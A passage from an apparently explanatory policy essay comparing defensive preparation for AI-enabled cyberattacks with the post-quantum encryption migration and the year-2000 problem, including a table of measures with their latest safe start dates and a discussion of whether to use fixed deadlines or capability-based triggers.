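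The group also recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Many websites combine ML-KEM with an older method based on elliptic curves. This helps if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but a quantum computer powerful enough for the new lattice attack could break the older method too. Protecting against that attack requires a second quantum-safe scheme that does not use lattices. NIST chose one, HQC, for standardisation in 2025, and the group wants more such schemes.

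Organisations may have to replace their encryption again, so they should also make the next change easier. If a hospital lists every place it uses encryption and buys products whose makers can replace the encryption with an update, a second change might take one year instead of seven. Horne, the NCSC's head, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised most others to take a measured approach and improve their general security.

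### The same sum for AI attacks

For AI attacks, let y be the time needed to carry out a defensive measure and z the time until attackers have the capability. Attackers cannot use a future model to break into a network as it exists today, so x, the time data must stay secret, mostly doesn't matter. The defense will be too late if y > z, so the latest safe starting date is y before the capability arrives.

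Open-weight models could match GPT-6 Astra by April 2027 if their recent lag holds, or by December if the NCSC's forecast is right, so the table uses the end of each month. The times for the first two measures are rough assumptions, and the time for the fourth assumes 100 engineers who already know the code.

| Measure | Time needed | Latest start for April | Latest start for December |
|---|---|---|---|
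| Adding a second login factor and taking management pages off the internet | 1 month | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| Practising a full recovery from backups | 2 months | February 2027 | October 2027 |
| Getting a patch onto 95% of systems, if the unpatched share halves every 30 days | 4.3 months | December 2026 | August 2027 |
| Fixing the 4,458 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November | 2 to 12 months | April 2026 to February 2027 | December 2026 to October 2027 |
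| Removing unsupported network equipment from federal agencies | 12 to 18 months | October 2025 to April 2026 | June to December 2026 |
| Cutting memory errors by 86% by writing all new code in safe languages | 5 years | April 2022 | December 2022 |

A small organisation can still finish the first two measures, even if it has to ask its IT provider for help. The open-source repairs are possible only if funders find the engineers almost immediately. In February 2026, CISA ordered the removal of unsupported equipment, which is soon enough for December 2027 but may be too late for April. Makers should have switched to safer programming languages by 2022, as Google did for much of Android's new code.

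A measure that misses the date can still be useful. A maker that switches to memory-safe languages now will have far fewer memory errors by 2031, when attackers will have better models than GPT-6 Astra. An agency that has removed only half of its old routers by April has still closed half of those entry points to attackers. The table is therefore more useful for deciding which measures to do first than for deciding which to abandon.

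### Where the comparison breaks down

AI attack capability arrives gradually and reaches different attackers at different times, so it has no fixed deadline like 1 January 2000. Models may be able to take over badly run networks a year before they can break into well-run ones, so z, the time until the threat arrives, differs between a school and a bank. Governments also cannot rely on a single dramatic failure to mark the start of the danger.

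Attackers also adapt, unlike date faults. Programmers who had fixed 999 of 1,000 systems by the end of 1999 had removed most of the risk, but an attacker can look for the one unfixed system and use it to reach the others. GAO's 1999 report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* called the date change a major test of the country's ability to protect its infrastructure, but warned that continuous hostile attacks would raise a much broader range of problems. Defenses against AI also need updating in a way that corrected date routines did not, because a firewall rule that stops this year's models may fail against next year's.

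Quantum computing is closer to the AI case than the year 2000 problem is, because nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break today's encryption. Progress in quantum computing is harder to monitor than progress in AI, since an intelligence agency that could break encryption would probably keep it secret. AI developers and government testers can measure what new models do, so officials can get some warning before those abilities spread.

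### Choosing between dates and triggers

Without a natural deadline, governments can set a date or agree on a trigger, an event that starts a prepared response. CISA already uses a trigger when it starts the deadline for fixing a flaw after confirming an attack on it. A trigger for AI could be a test result, such as any model completing a range like Zero Energy for less than $1,000. Agencies could then shorten their patching deadlines, and hospitals could put recovery staff on call.

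Whether a measure should have a trigger or a fixed date depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones. If the lag is at least four months, a trigger based on the best models gives four months' warning, as long as their test results are published on the day of release. Measures that take less than four months can wait for the trigger. Slower ones, such as replacing equipment or rewriting code, need a fixed date and have to begin before anyone is sure of the danger.

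In practice the warning may be much shorter. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but AISI did not publish its Zero Energy results until 1 December, when more than half of a four-month warning had passed. Testers could avoid this delay if developers gave them the model before release and the testers published a simple pass or fail on release day.

A deadline that governments choose also needs consequences, because people can ignore it or lobby to move it. Suppliers have a reason to meet the NSA's deadline for new equipment because they lose sales if they miss it, and FedRAMP's deadline for cloud providers works the same way. Agencies have no sales to lose, but public report cards like those of the 1990s could add pressure on them.

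Triggers should also be able to end work. When the estimated failure rate for embedded chips fell to 0.001%, a rule agreed in advance could have ended routine checks on all but the most critical equipment. For AI, officials could drop a measure if repeated tests showed that it did not hinder current models. They would also need to record costs and results from the start. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the year 2000 problem, and according to Quiggin, the official accounting ran to 17 pages and did not attempt to compare costs and benefits.
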